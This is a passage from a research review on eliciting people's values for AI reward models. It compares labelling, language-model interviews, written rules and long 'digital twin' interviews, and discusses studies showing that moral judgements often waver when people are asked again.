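Blair and colleagues didn't train an agent on any of these rewards, but they cite Kwon and colleagues' finding that agents' accuracy closely followed that of the reward models used to train them. This is only partly reassuring, because a balanced accuracy of 68% means that the reward model misclassifies about a third of clips, averaged across respectful and disrespectful ones, and training would favour any bad behaviour that it mistakenly rewards.

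### Five minutes of questions or five minutes of labels

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* reports a larger experiment with a fairer comparison. All 388 participants had up to five minutes, whichever method they used, and GPT-4 made all the predictions. Each person used only one method, so labellers hadn't already had a dialogue.

The researchers compared the three types of question in GATE, their interviewing method, with different alternatives in each task.

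| Task | Participants | Test cases | Alternatives to GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which online articles someone would read | 183 | 16 | Labels for random articles, labels for varied articles, written instructions |
| When it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread | 121 | 28 | Written instructions |
| What a valid email address looks like | 84 | 54 | Written instructions |

The researchers scored each method by the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's real answer. If GPT-4 put the probability of "yes" at 0.8, the method scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. They then calculated how much this score had improved after each minute and added up the improvements over time as the area under the curve.

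This measure gives a higher total to methods that improve the score sooner. Suppose one method is 6, 8, 8, 8 and 8 points above its starting score after successive minutes, and another is 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8 points above. Both finish with an eight-point gain, but the totals are 38 for the faster method and 27 for the slower one.

For articles, GATE's open questions did significantly better than both kinds of labelling and better than written instructions. This is the most direct evidence that a short dialogue can beat labels, since both methods took the same time and the same model processed the results. Labellers could also add short phrases to their yes-or-no answers.

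However, reading preferences suit dialogue well. Someone can say in one sentence that they like science but not finance, which covers thousands of articles. Conveying the same preference by labelling one article at a time takes much longer. At the pace of the farm study, a person could give only about 18 labels in five minutes.

The experiment also used a fairly weak form of labelling, because GPT-4 had no labels from other users to learn from. The personalised reward models of Shenfeld and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues had such labels, and a recommendation service usually would too.

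We can learn much less from the moral task, which the researchers call "very simplistic". They had no existing pool of bread-stealing cases for people to label, so they compared GATE only with written instructions. None of the question types was significantly better than those instructions, but with about 30 people per method, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Participants who judged cases written by GPT-4 were doing something close to labelling, but the significance tests compared GATE with the alternatives, not the question types with each other.

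In the email task, open questions beat written instructions, which made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information about the person. The researchers didn't test labelling in this task, so the result is mainly evidence that complete instructions are hard to write.

### What changed between the two versions

The 2023 preprint of *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* concluded that GATE's methods "outperform" existing ones, while the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 says they "match or outperform" them. The preprint also reported that GATE beat written instructions in seven of ten settings on the measure that rewards speed, and in six of ten on the absolute measure. The 2025 results section omits this count and reports that open questions only matched written instructions on the moral task.

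An appendix to the 2025 version compares the methods by their scores at the end of the five minutes, regardless of how quickly they reached them. GATE still generally scored higher, but the differences weren't always significant. The researchers think GATE reaches a good level sooner and then levels off. Part of its advantage may disappear when people have more time.

Another measure was based only on how well GPT-4 separated the cases a person accepted from those they rejected, not on the exact probabilities. GATE's improvements were smaller on this measure, especially for open questions, and varied more between people.

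The 2025 version also tests other language models. With GPT-4o reading the original transcripts, open questions still performed clearly best for articles but did worse on email addresses. One participant had answered "no" when GPT-4 asked whether an address needed a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted "user@domain.edu" as valid. GPT-4o relied on the earlier answer and predicted a rejection, while GPT-4 correctly predicted acceptance. A newer model can therefore do worse if it gives too much weight to a careless answer.

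Mixtral, an open-source model, did about as well as GPT-4 at asking questions and making predictions about articles. But it tended to keep asking about one topic. After a participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about how running could prepare people for emergencies.

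The researchers had also tried letting people converse freely with a language model, but gave up because the model repeated itself, became incoherent or strayed from the task. Current models are much better at long conversations, so this failure may be weak evidence of what they could do now.

Testing newer interviewers would be cheaper if language models could play the participants. Simulated participants gave a similar ranking of the methods to real participants in the article and email tasks but not in the moral task, so evidence about moral dialogue has to come from people.

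### Whether the questions influenced people or wore them out

GATE checked whether talking to GPT-4 had shifted people's views. For each test case, it compared the share of people who said yes after a GATE interview with the share who said yes after writing instructions on their own. The shares were similar, which suggests that the interviews didn't push everyone in the same direction. But the interviews could have changed many people's minds without changing the shares, if they made some people stricter about stealing and others more lenient.

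People could also look back at their earlier answers while judging the test cases. The researchers told them not to follow those answers if a new case suggested something different, but couldn't check whether they obeyed. Anyone who followed their earlier answers anyway would have made the dialogue look more accurate than it was.

Participants found GATE's questions no more mentally demanding than writing instructions, and often less so. Labelling and yes-or-no questions were among the easiest. The written instructions were less complete than participants had thought. On the article task, people who wrote instructions rated how well these covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. On the moral task, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

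### Rules people wrote and models learned from their choices

An older project, *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), let people choose between two models of their own values, one learned from their choices and one they had written themselves. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes surplus food from donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. The participants were staff, donors, volunteers and people from the receiving organisations.

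Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of organisations and said which one in each pair should get a donation. The organisations differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and how long they had gone without a donation. Participants explained their thinking aloud, but the researchers fitted a linear model to the choices alone. In a later session, each participant wrote a scoring rule that gave points for the same features, tried it on a few pairs and adjusted it.

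The 15 people who completed the project then judged 50 new pairs. The researchers showed each person both models, named "Model X" and "Model Y", with graphs of how each model scored the features. The researchers also went through every pair where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people chose the model learned from their choices, and five chose their own rules.

Lee and colleagues report the accuracy of both the learned model and the written rules for 14 people. The learned model predicted the new choices better for ten of them, the written rules did better for three, and the two tied for one. Averaged over the 14 people, accuracy was 83% for the learned models and 78% for the written rules. Individual results varied widely. One volunteer's written rules predicted 80% of choices, while the learned model predicted only 56%.

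One participant, from a shelter and food pantry, chose his own rules over the learned model, although his rules predicted only 76% of his choices and the model predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles, and he trusted the careful process of writing rules more than his answers to individual pairs. He therefore rejected using those answers as the standard, as held-out accuracy does.

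A staff member also noticed a conflict between her principles and her choices, but she resolved it the opposite way. Her rules favoured poorer neighbourhoods, while her choices gave more weight to travel time and the date of the last donation. When she compared the two models, she decided that her rules were too idealistic and chose the model learned from her choices.

The result favours labelling, but reflection and timing may have contributed to it. After writing their rules, 13 people answered another 50 to 100 comparisons, and the researchers retrained the learned models on those answers. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing her rules, she decided that size shouldn't matter, and she tried to apply this in the new comparisons, so her labels included the results of her reflection. For many people, the learned model was also the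 more recent one, so it may have better matched their current views.

Writing a scoring rule also differs from a dialogue, because nobody suggests considerations or makes a vague principle precise. But the project shows how the two methods can work together. People can label cases, put their principles into words, then label more cases with those principles in mind, and an ordinary model can learn from the final labels.

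Unlike the IRDA studies, Lee and colleagues also examined the decisions their models produced. They had 23 people's models vote on where 1,760 past donations should have gone, giving some groups' votes more weight than others. In this simulation, food was spread more evenly among organisations than under the staff's real decisions, and the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

### General priorities and casual chats

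Two studies from 2026 suggest that not every statement about a person's values improves predictions. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used PRISM, a public dataset. In it, 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of a chatbot's responses mattered to them, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Adding personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger model of what people in general prefer improved them by 1.11 points.

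These were survey answers about general qualities, with no follow-up questions. Two people can both say that accuracy matters to them and still disagree about which response is accurate. Chen and colleagues found that people's stated priorities were related to the qualities they perceived in responses, but gave little indication of which concrete features earned high ratings. IRDA's participants, by contrast, explained their verdicts on particular clips, so their statements were already connected to features a model could find in a new clip.

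*AI and My Values* (2026) compared two charts of each participant's values, one from an established survey and one that a language model had inferred from casual conversations. Without knowing which was which, 75% of participants said the survey chart represented them better. The two charts correlated only moderately, at about 0.58 across 19 values. The model did better on items that people found ambiguous in the survey, but it had little evidence about values that never came up in conversation. One woman who preferred her survey chart said she had shown only small parts of herself in the chats.

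## Whether long interviews predict a person's choices better than structured answers

Conversations of five to fifteen minutes, like those in GATE and IRDA, may be too short to find out what someone values. Researchers have tried interviews of up to two hours to build "digital twins", language models meant to answer as a particular person would. The model reads a person's interview transcript or questionnaire answers and predicts how they answered other questions.

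A verbal reward model does something similar when it reads a conversation and predicts whether the person would call some behaviour acceptable. But the evidence from digital twins is indirect, because the people in these studies answered questions about their own lives, opinions and purchases, not about how an AI system should behave, and nobody trained a system on the predictions. The interviewers also weren't trying to test or improve anyone's views. The studies can show how much a transcript helps a model predict someone's other answers, but not whether talking improved those answers.

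### Two reference points

Suppose 80% of people think a patient's social status should never affect who gets a kidney. A model that predicts this answer for everyone will be right 80% of the time without any information about them as individuals. The majority answer is therefore the natural baseline, and interviews have added useful information about individuals only if a model using them is right more than 80% of the time.

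Test-retest agreement, or how often people repeat their own answers, gives a rough idea of how much better a model could predict those answers. A model can exceed this rate. If Maria says "yes" to a question 80% of the time, two of her answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time. Still, a model whose accuracy comes close to a person's own consistency has probably learned most of what there is to learn about their answers.

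### Attitudes, personality and money

The largest study is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. It followed a script about their life story, family, work, health and politics, and added about 80 follow-up questions per person. Participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' lives and opinions, and a personality test. They also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of $5 to share with a stranger. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

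In the paper's 2026 version, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers from different kinds of information. For the games, the table gives the average distance between predicted and real choices on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

| Basis for the prediction | Social survey (accuracy) | Personality (correlation) | Games (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common or average answer | 59.3% | – | 0.28 |
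| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

On the social survey, the interview and the structured answers were equally useful. Each closed half the gap between the accuracy of guessing the majority answer and the consistency of people's own answers, and together they closed two-thirds of it. The information they provided was partly different, as the interview better predicted answers about people's background, work and religion, while the structured answers better predicted attitudes.

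The structured answers had an advantage, because the researchers removed the question they were predicting but left similar ones in. For example, when the model predicted someone's view of sex before marriage, it was given their view of sex between young teenagers. The interview script had no questions that similar to the ones being predicted, because Park and colleagues had dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated part of it.

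When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each two-hour interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, the result was 68.7%, so the accuracy came mainly from the facts people mentioned, not from how they spoke.

Structured answers are also easy to combine across people. Park and colleagues trained decision trees, a statistical method that uses no language model, on other participants' answers to the questions they wanted to predict. With only demographics and survey answers, the trees reached 72.6%, about the same as Opus 5.5 with the survey answers and the interview. Personalised reward models benefit similarly from other users' labels. Predictions from interviews can also improve with other people's data. A small language model trained on other participants' interviews and survey answers reached 75.2%, the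 best result in the study.

None of this helped with the economic games, where predicting the average choice for everyone worked as well as predicting from a two-hour interview. People's own choices two weeks later were closer to their original ones than any of these predictions, so there were individual differences to learn. But the simulated players tended to maximise their earnings more than real people did, and the extra information didn't correct this.

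The participants came from an online panel and were somewhat more educated and more Democratic than the US population. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. The researchers collected the data before the company was founded, and the poor results on the games do little to serve its interests.

### Predicting answers to dilemmas

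Choosing between kidney patients is more like the dilemmas in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) than like the social survey. The researchers had a language model interview 46 people in writing for about an hour. The model asked ten open questions on subjects such as fears, value conflicts and how people make decisions, then three to five follow-up questions based on the answers. Participants then responded to 25 dilemmas, including what to do about a friend who keeps cancelling plans and whether to release a suspect when the evidence is weak.

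GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of the responses correctly when given the full interview and 39.2% when given no information about the person. The majority answer was right 40.7% of the time. The interview's gain of 0.8 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to 4.1. With only 46 participants, the study could have missed a small benefit, but probably not one as large as the ten points that interviews added on the social survey. A second model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, did slightly worse with the interview than without it.

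The dilemmas themselves may be part of the problem. Each of five pairs of questions posed one trade-off in two ways. One pair, for instance, asked about giving to local or global causes, first as a choice and then as a rating. Participants took the same side in only 33% of these pairs. Random answers would have matched about 29% of the time, given the options available.

Some of this inconsistency may be reasonable, since the paired questions described different situations. But if many of the answers were close to arbitrary, no interview could have predicted them. Su and colleagues never repeated the dilemmas, so we don't know how accurate the predictions could have been. Other researchers have asked people the same moral questions again, and their results help estimate how much of the inconsistency is noise.

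### What was missing from the transcripts

When a prediction is wrong, either the transcript lacked the necessary information or the model failed to use it. Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 453 wrong predictions to try to find out which. Claude looked for a passage in the transcript that made one option more likely than the others. If it found one, it checked whether GPT-5 had cited that passage and, if so, what had gone wrong in GPT-5's reasoning.

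| Reason for the wrong prediction | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the transcript separated the options | 85.0% |
| GPT-5 missed the relevant passage | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 failed to combine passages from different answers | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 drew the wrong conclusion from the right passage | 6.8% |

In most of the cases in the first row, the transcript did include something related to the dilemma. A participant who said that loyalty matters a lot to her, for example, might talk the problem through with the friend who keeps cancelling, or she might feel let down and end the friendship.

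This audit was open to hindsight bias because Opus knew each person's real answer and whether the prediction was wrong. Su and colleagues therefore ran a second audit, in which Opus saw only the transcript and the question. It examined all 782 combinations of a participant and a multiple-choice dilemma and found relevant evidence in 52% of them, but most of that evidence was weak. The person had said something explicit about the kind of situation in the dilemma in only nine cases.

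When the transcript contained evidence about a choice, the option it pointed to was the person's real choice 35% of the time. The majority answer was right in 48% of the same cases, so following the transcript would have been less accurate than always picking the majority answer. GPT-5 was barely more accurate on cases with evidence (43.1%) than on cases without it (41.0%), and the difference was about the same when it hadn't read the transcript.

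The 85% figure is less precise than it looks because it includes cases where a passage supported the wrong option as strongly as the right one. Language models also did all the auditing, and nobody checked their verdicts by hand, although an audit by a second model gave a higher share, 90.5%. More importantly, the first audit doesn't distinguish a poor interview from an arbitrary answer. If someone picked an option on a whim, nothing in the transcript would explain it, however good the interviewer was.

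Park and colleagues ran a similar check, which helps explain their results. They used Opus to assess how often 200 of their transcripts contained the answer to each question, either stated outright or clear enough to infer.

| Type of question | Stated | Stated or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 32% | 70% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 2% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% |
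| Choices in the economic games | 0% | 5.5% |

Interviews helped most on questions that people had more or less answered during them, and least on the games, where the interviews gave the least indication of the answer. Even when an interview neither stated nor clearly implied the answer to a survey question, using it improved predictions by about five points over using demographics, apparently because the model picked up something more general about each person.

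GPT-5's few reasoning errors in Su and colleagues' study also matter for reward design, because they tended to be in the same direction. GPT-5 predicted that people would follow rules, keep the peace and honour every obligation. For example, it predicted that participants would try to repair the friendship with the unreliable friend, but some of them withdrew. A verbal reward model with this bias would make people's values look more agreeable than they are.

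### Whether adaptive questions help

One argument for dialogue is that an interviewer can adapt to what a person has just said. Su and colleagues tested this by also asking 26 participants four fixed questions, such as one about a time they had broken a rule they usually follow. GPT-5 predicted 40.2% of responses correctly from the core interview plus the adaptive follow-ups, and 39.4% from the core interview plus the fixed questions. The difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison isn't quite even, because the fixed questions produced less text and participants answered them after the dilemmas.

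In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with a larger experiment. They interviewed US homeowners about buying windows and doors. An AI interviewer asked 139 of them follow-up questions, while another 154 recorded spoken answers to fixed questions on the same topics. Language models then predicted how each person would rate two mailers and two commercials on five-point scales, and rank the three advertising claims in each of two sets.

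The adaptive interviews were richer. People said about 950 words on average, compared with about 610 in the fixed interviews, and covered more topics. The researchers identified 238 different customer needs from the adaptive interviews and 188 from the fixed ones, even though there were fewer adaptive interviews.

None of this led to better predictions. Predicted ratings were off by about 1.03 points on average with either kind of interview, and rankings were equally accurate with both. With demographics alone, predicted ratings were off by 1.08 to 1.10 points, so the interviews helped only slightly. Even that improvement may not be due to the interviews, because the models given them also received answers to four short questionnaires about things like price-consciousness.

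Deng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues made no comparison of this kind, so their results can't show whether adaptive questions helped. They also suspect that the two-hour interviews did well partly because they covered the same areas of life as the survey.

These results count against the idea that adaptive questions are valuable in themselves. But the interviewers adapted their questions to learn more about the person, or about how they buy windows, without knowing what the model would later have to predict. GATE's interviewer had a description of the task and chose its questions to suit. An interviewer who knows that the hospital must choose between kidney patients can ask about waiting time, whereas one who wants to understand Maria as a person may spend an hour on her childhood.

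### One answer to a similar question

Deng and colleagues also tried giving the model information much closer to what it had to predict. When it predicted someone's ratings of one commercial, for example, they also gave it that person's ratings of the other commercial and the reasons for them. This reduced the average error from 1.03 points to 0.85, an improvement more than three times as large as the one from adding the adaptive interview and questionnaires to demographics.

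However, the model may have learned only how generous the person was with high ratings. That wouldn't help a reward model, which has to learn which options a person prefers. Rankings are a better test because even a generous person has to put one claim first. Deng and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Giving the model the person's rankings of a different set of claims raised τ only from 0.35 to 0.37, which could be due to chance.

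The extra information also contained both a verdict and an explanation, so the experiment can't show which one helped. It would have been useful to give some models only the ratings, as a plain label, and others only the explanation.

As a final check, the model was given the person's explanation of the ratings or ranking it had to predict. Its predicted ratings were still off by 0.74 points on average. For the ranking of claims, τ rose to 0.61, but people were explaining why they put one claim first, which often reveals their top choice. Starting with the correct top choice and guessing the order of the other two would give an average τ of 0.67. So even a person's explanation of a specific judgement leaves much of that judgement unexplained, at least when people are reacting to adverts.

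People may not reason much about adverts. Another language model scored the explanations from 0 (purely intuitive) to 4 (analytical). People's comments on the mailers averaged 1.3, while those the models wrote on their behalf averaged 2.2. Decisions about patients probably involve more deliberation, so the results may not carry over to them. Deng and colleagues also studied only one product and used a small, fast model for the predictions.

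### Whether people recognise themselves

In *AI and My Values*, 15 of the 20 people who compared two charts of their values preferred the one from a questionnaire to the one inferred from their chats. If people were equally likely to prefer either chart, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time.

The questionnaire had some advantages. It asked three questions about each of 19 values, and participants may have recognised their own answers in the chart. The model worked from about 160 casual messages per person, sent over days or weeks. It tended to overestimate how much people cared about independence and underestimate how much they cared about tradition. More messages might not have helped. The five people who preferred the model's chart had sent an average of 154 messages, compared with 161 for the others, though five people are too few to settle the question.

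The participants were all in their twenties and came from the researchers' own networks, so the 75% shouldn't be generalized to other people. The study also used casual chat, a much weaker method than an interview. Its most useful finding for reward design may be that 13 of the 20 participants ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values, even though most had just preferred the questionnaire. Being impressed by a system's insight is therefore poor evidence that the system has captured someone's values correctly.

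### From general values to particular cases

Park and colleagues found a large gain on the social survey and none in the games, using the same people, interviews and model for both. Differences between samples or models therefore can't explain the contrast. The most likely reason is that the interviews and the survey both covered politics, religion and family, but nobody had talked in the interviews about splitting money with a stranger.

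Attitudes and choices may also differ in a deeper way. Someone who is asked whether premarital sex is wrong can report a view they already hold. A dilemma makes them weigh one concern against another, perhaps for the first time. If they form the preference while answering, an earlier interview can't contain it. Su and colleagues offer a related explanation, that interviews reveal a person's traits but not how they decide. Their evidence that interviews reveal traits is thin. The follow-up questions raised GPT-5's success rate at guessing people's Myers-Briggs personality types from 33% to 54%, but this is a crude measure based on the types participants reported. On the Big Five, a better-established measure of personality, the improvement was only about one percentage point.

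General values also don't specify how a person makes trade-offs. Two people may both say that years of life and waiting time matter, although one counts a year of waiting as two years of life and the other counts it as six months of life. A two-hour interview about their upbringing, faith and politics might not reveal this difference, but asking them to choose between two carefully selected patients would, as in the earlier example of active learning.

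The poor results for long interviews are therefore only weak evidence against reflective dialogue about cases. IRDA's users discussed clips from the same simulated farm that the reward model would have to judge, and GATE asked about stealing bread before predicting verdicts on stealing bread. The interview results are, however, evidence against the idea that a model can use general knowledge of a person to infer what they would want an AI system to do.

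It isn't clear how closely the questions must match the choices being predicted. Su and colleagues asked fixed questions about compromises and broken rules, which were closer to the dilemmas than a life story is. GPT-5 often cited the answers, but its predictions didn't improve. Questions about the same kind of conflict may not be enough if the person never has to make the same trade-off.

Cost is another reason to ask about cases. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games, and they think such detailed material is worth collecting mainly when researchers will reuse it for many purposes. A hospital that only needs to know how to rank kidney patients could spend the same two hours asking someone to compare pairs of patients. At the pace of the labellers in the driving study, that person could label about 500 pairs, or discuss far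 fewer cases in depth. None of these studies compared the two uses of the time, so we don't yet know whether the discussion would be worth the labels it replaced.

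## Whether moral answers are stable and whether reflection steadies them

Interviews may fail to predict people's answers to dilemmas because the same people would answer differently a week later. Researchers can check this by repeating questions, as Boerstler and colleagues did with dilemmas about pairs of kidney patients. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, then analysed the answers of the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300. Six pairs appeared in every session. In the second study, they appeared twice per session, so someone who finished all ten sessions judged each pair 20 times. The researchers designed three of these pairs to have an obvious answer and three to divide people.

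| Pair in the second study | Answers favouring the more popular patient | How often people chose their own usual patient |
|---|---|---|
| Three obvious pairs | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| First controversial pair | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Second controversial pair | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Third controversial pair | 71.9% | 87.9% |

In the first study, only one pair divided people as intended, and on that pair participants chose their usual patient 89.7% of the time. On controversial pairs, then, people went against their usual answer about 10% to 14% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%, but no result for these pairs reaches 18%.

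Answers to the second controversial pair split almost evenly between the two patients, but individuals were fairly consistent, so the split came mostly from disagreement between people rather than indecision. Individual consistency on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 participants were fully consistent on all six pairs.

The true figures may be somewhat lower. People who dropped out early may have been less careful, and by the tenth session some participants may have recognised a pair despite the reshuffling and repeated their earlier answer.

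### Close calls

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the second study, participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answers on the second controversial pair. Having too much to compare doesn't explain the changes either, since people were 99% consistent on one of the obvious pairs even though its patients differed in all five features.

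A better explanation is that the two patients seemed nearly equal. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices and used it to calculate the gap in scores between the patients in each pair. On the controversial pairs, people with larger gaps answered more consistently (*r* = 0.43). Part of this correlation may be automatic, because the choices used to fit the scores included the repeated pairs. Someone who keeps switching between two patients will get similar scores for them, whatever the reason for the switching.

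This complicates labelling. Active learning selects pairs that a person finds nearly equal because her answers on them reveal the most about her trade-offs, but those answers are also her least reliable.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people generally chose. They fitted a separate model to each session's answers, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, flexible models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, surprisingly close to the 73.4% agreement between models of two different people.

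However, 60 answers are not much data for fitting a model. When the researchers fitted models to an imaginary participant who followed one fixed rule, the models from different sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could therefore come from the fitting. The comparison with strangers was also uneven, because the models used for it learned from all of a person's sessions, which gave them up to ten times as much data. The six-point difference therefore probably understates how much more closely people agree with themselves than with strangers.

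### The ceiling on accuracy

If a person picks her usual patient 86% of the time and her answers are independent, two of her answers will match about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). A model that always predicts her usual choice will be right 86% of the time, and no model can do better without information about what made her deviate on a particular day.

Developers who collect one label per pair get this inconsistency in both their training and test labels. They can reduce it in the training labels by repeating the question. If they ask a person three times and take the majority answer, the chance that it matches her usual choice is 0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14, or about 95%.

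| Times they ask about each pair | Majority matches her usual choice | Majority predicts one new answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 76% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% |
| 5 | 98% | 84% |
| No limit | 100% | 86% |

The last column can't go above 86%, because each prediction is still tested against a single answer. Developers who repeat the test questions too can tell whether a model is wrong about the person or she just gave an unusual answer.

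These calculations treat everyone as equally consistent. If half of the participants always picked the same patient and the other half picked their usual patient 72% of the time, the average would still be 86%, but two answers from the same person would match about 80% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues found roughly this spread. A model could predict the first group's answers perfectly but the second group's no better than 72% of the time, so a single ceiling for the whole group can be misleading.

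The ceiling is also higher for easier pairs. Across all six repeated pairs in the second study, people chose their usual patient 93% of the time. The ceiling is unknown for most pairs in the survey, because they were random combinations of features that participants saw only once. If it is similar, a dialogue could hardly predict these people's choices better than Boerstler and colleagues' flexible models, which predicted 89% of them on average.

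### Slips, uncertainty and changes of view

Repeated labels cancel out random slips, such as misreading the screen or clicking the wrong button. But slips should be about as common on easy pairs as on hard ones, and people went against their usual answer on the easy pairs no more than 1% of the time. In the second study, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Slips therefore probably explain only a small part of the inconsistency on controversial pairs.

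If a person is unsure because two patients seem nearly equal, more labels will show how close the choice is, but taking the majority would discard this information. Someone who picks A 11 times out of 20 sees the pair as almost a tie, and a system that always gave A the kidney would misrepresent her. Boerstler and colleagues point out that she may have a stable outlook, in which she is indifferent and picks either patient. The choice still matters to the patients, so the designers need a fair way to break the tie.

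Averaging a person's answers is most harmful when she has changed her mind. Suppose Maria picks A in her first five sessions and B in the last five. Her stability is 50%, the same as if she had tossed a coin each time, and her average label makes her look indifferent even though she held two definite views. The order of her answers would show the difference, so developers need to record the date of each answer and ask more than twice.

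In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) asked 288 participants three times about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated each sacrifice from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), then rated it again about a week later. These two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66, and 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not".

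This 14% is how often two answers to the same dilemma conflict. The similar figure for kidney patients measures how often people depart from their *usual* answer, and if someone does that 14% of the time, two of their answers will conflict 24% of the time. A 14% conflict rate corresponds to giving one's usual answer about 92% of the time, so the verdicts on these dilemmas were somewhat steadier than those on the controversial kidney pairs.

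After another week, 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time. The odds of a reversal this time were about five times higher where someone had already reversed once, whereas people who had made a lasting change of mind should have kept their new verdicts. Only 16% of participants reported changing their mind through thought or discussion, and they accounted for about a fifth of the first set of reversals. Most of the reversals therefore look like wavering, which repeated labels can measure.

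In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues showed across six studies with 719 participants that people's view of which of two actions is more moral can reverse depending on how researchers ask. Repeating a question in the same format doesn't remove the format's influence, so someone who only ever sees one format might answer consistently without anyone noticing its effect.

The question format also affects how consistent answers are. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* measured people's stated life values twice within minutes, too soon for the values to have changed much. People were more consistent when they picked the best and worst items from small sets than when they ranked the items. Developers may therefore be able to get steadier answers by changing the question format.

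### Whether thinking longer helps

Supporters of dialogue could reply that people waver because they have never worked out what they think. Someone who has decided how many years of life a year of waiting is worth should give the same answer each time they choose between the same two patients.

Experiments so far give little support to the idea that reflection steadies moral answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This half took a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others.

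In one case, someone flips a switch to divert a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. In another, someone pushes or drops a person into the boxcar's path. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), participants rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average when they saw that case first and 4.2 when they saw it second.

Wording mattered even more. In a scenario where a disaster threatened hundreds of lives, participants chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, but 32% did when equivalent options described how many would be saved.

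Reflection didn't measurably reduce either effect, although the study was large enough to detect fairly small reductions. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were just as susceptible. Reflection did change some judgements. Of those told to reflect, 39% rated the two boxcar cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) also reports that thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms. Reflection can evidently change people's views without making them any less dependent on which case they saw first.

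A conversation can do more than a pause, because an interviewer can show someone both wordings and point out the conflict. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants faced a second disaster with the opposite wording, but nobody pointed out the change. Their choices then moved closer to an even split, perhaps because some people wanted to be consistent with their first answer. If so, their two answers agreed better, but the wording they happened to see first had influenced both. The first case in an interview could likewise influence every later answer.

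Reflection might still help people tell good arguments from bad ones. Using the story of the brother and sister who have sex, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) reported that people with time to think found a strong argument in the siblings' defence more persuasive than a weak one. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two attempts to repeat the result with larger samples, of 347 and 717 Czech students. Some had two minutes to consider the argument and others had no extra time. The extra time did not change how much the argument's strength mattered in either attempt.

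Most people also keep their first answer when they read reasons against it. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had participants choose an option in a dilemma, then evaluate reasons for that option, for the other one, or for both. Those who evaluated opposing reasons changed their choice slightly more often than those who evaluated supporting ones, but in every group most people kept their choice. Participants also rated the reasons on their own side more favourably.

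Most people kept their answer when they had just read arguments against it, but more than half of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants reversed at least one of six verdicts when retested a week later, though nobody had given them a reason to. The studies used different dilemmas and methods, but people may feel committed to an answer they have just given. If so, checking someone's consistency at the end of an interview will make the interview look more effective than it was.

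### Exercises that help patients decide

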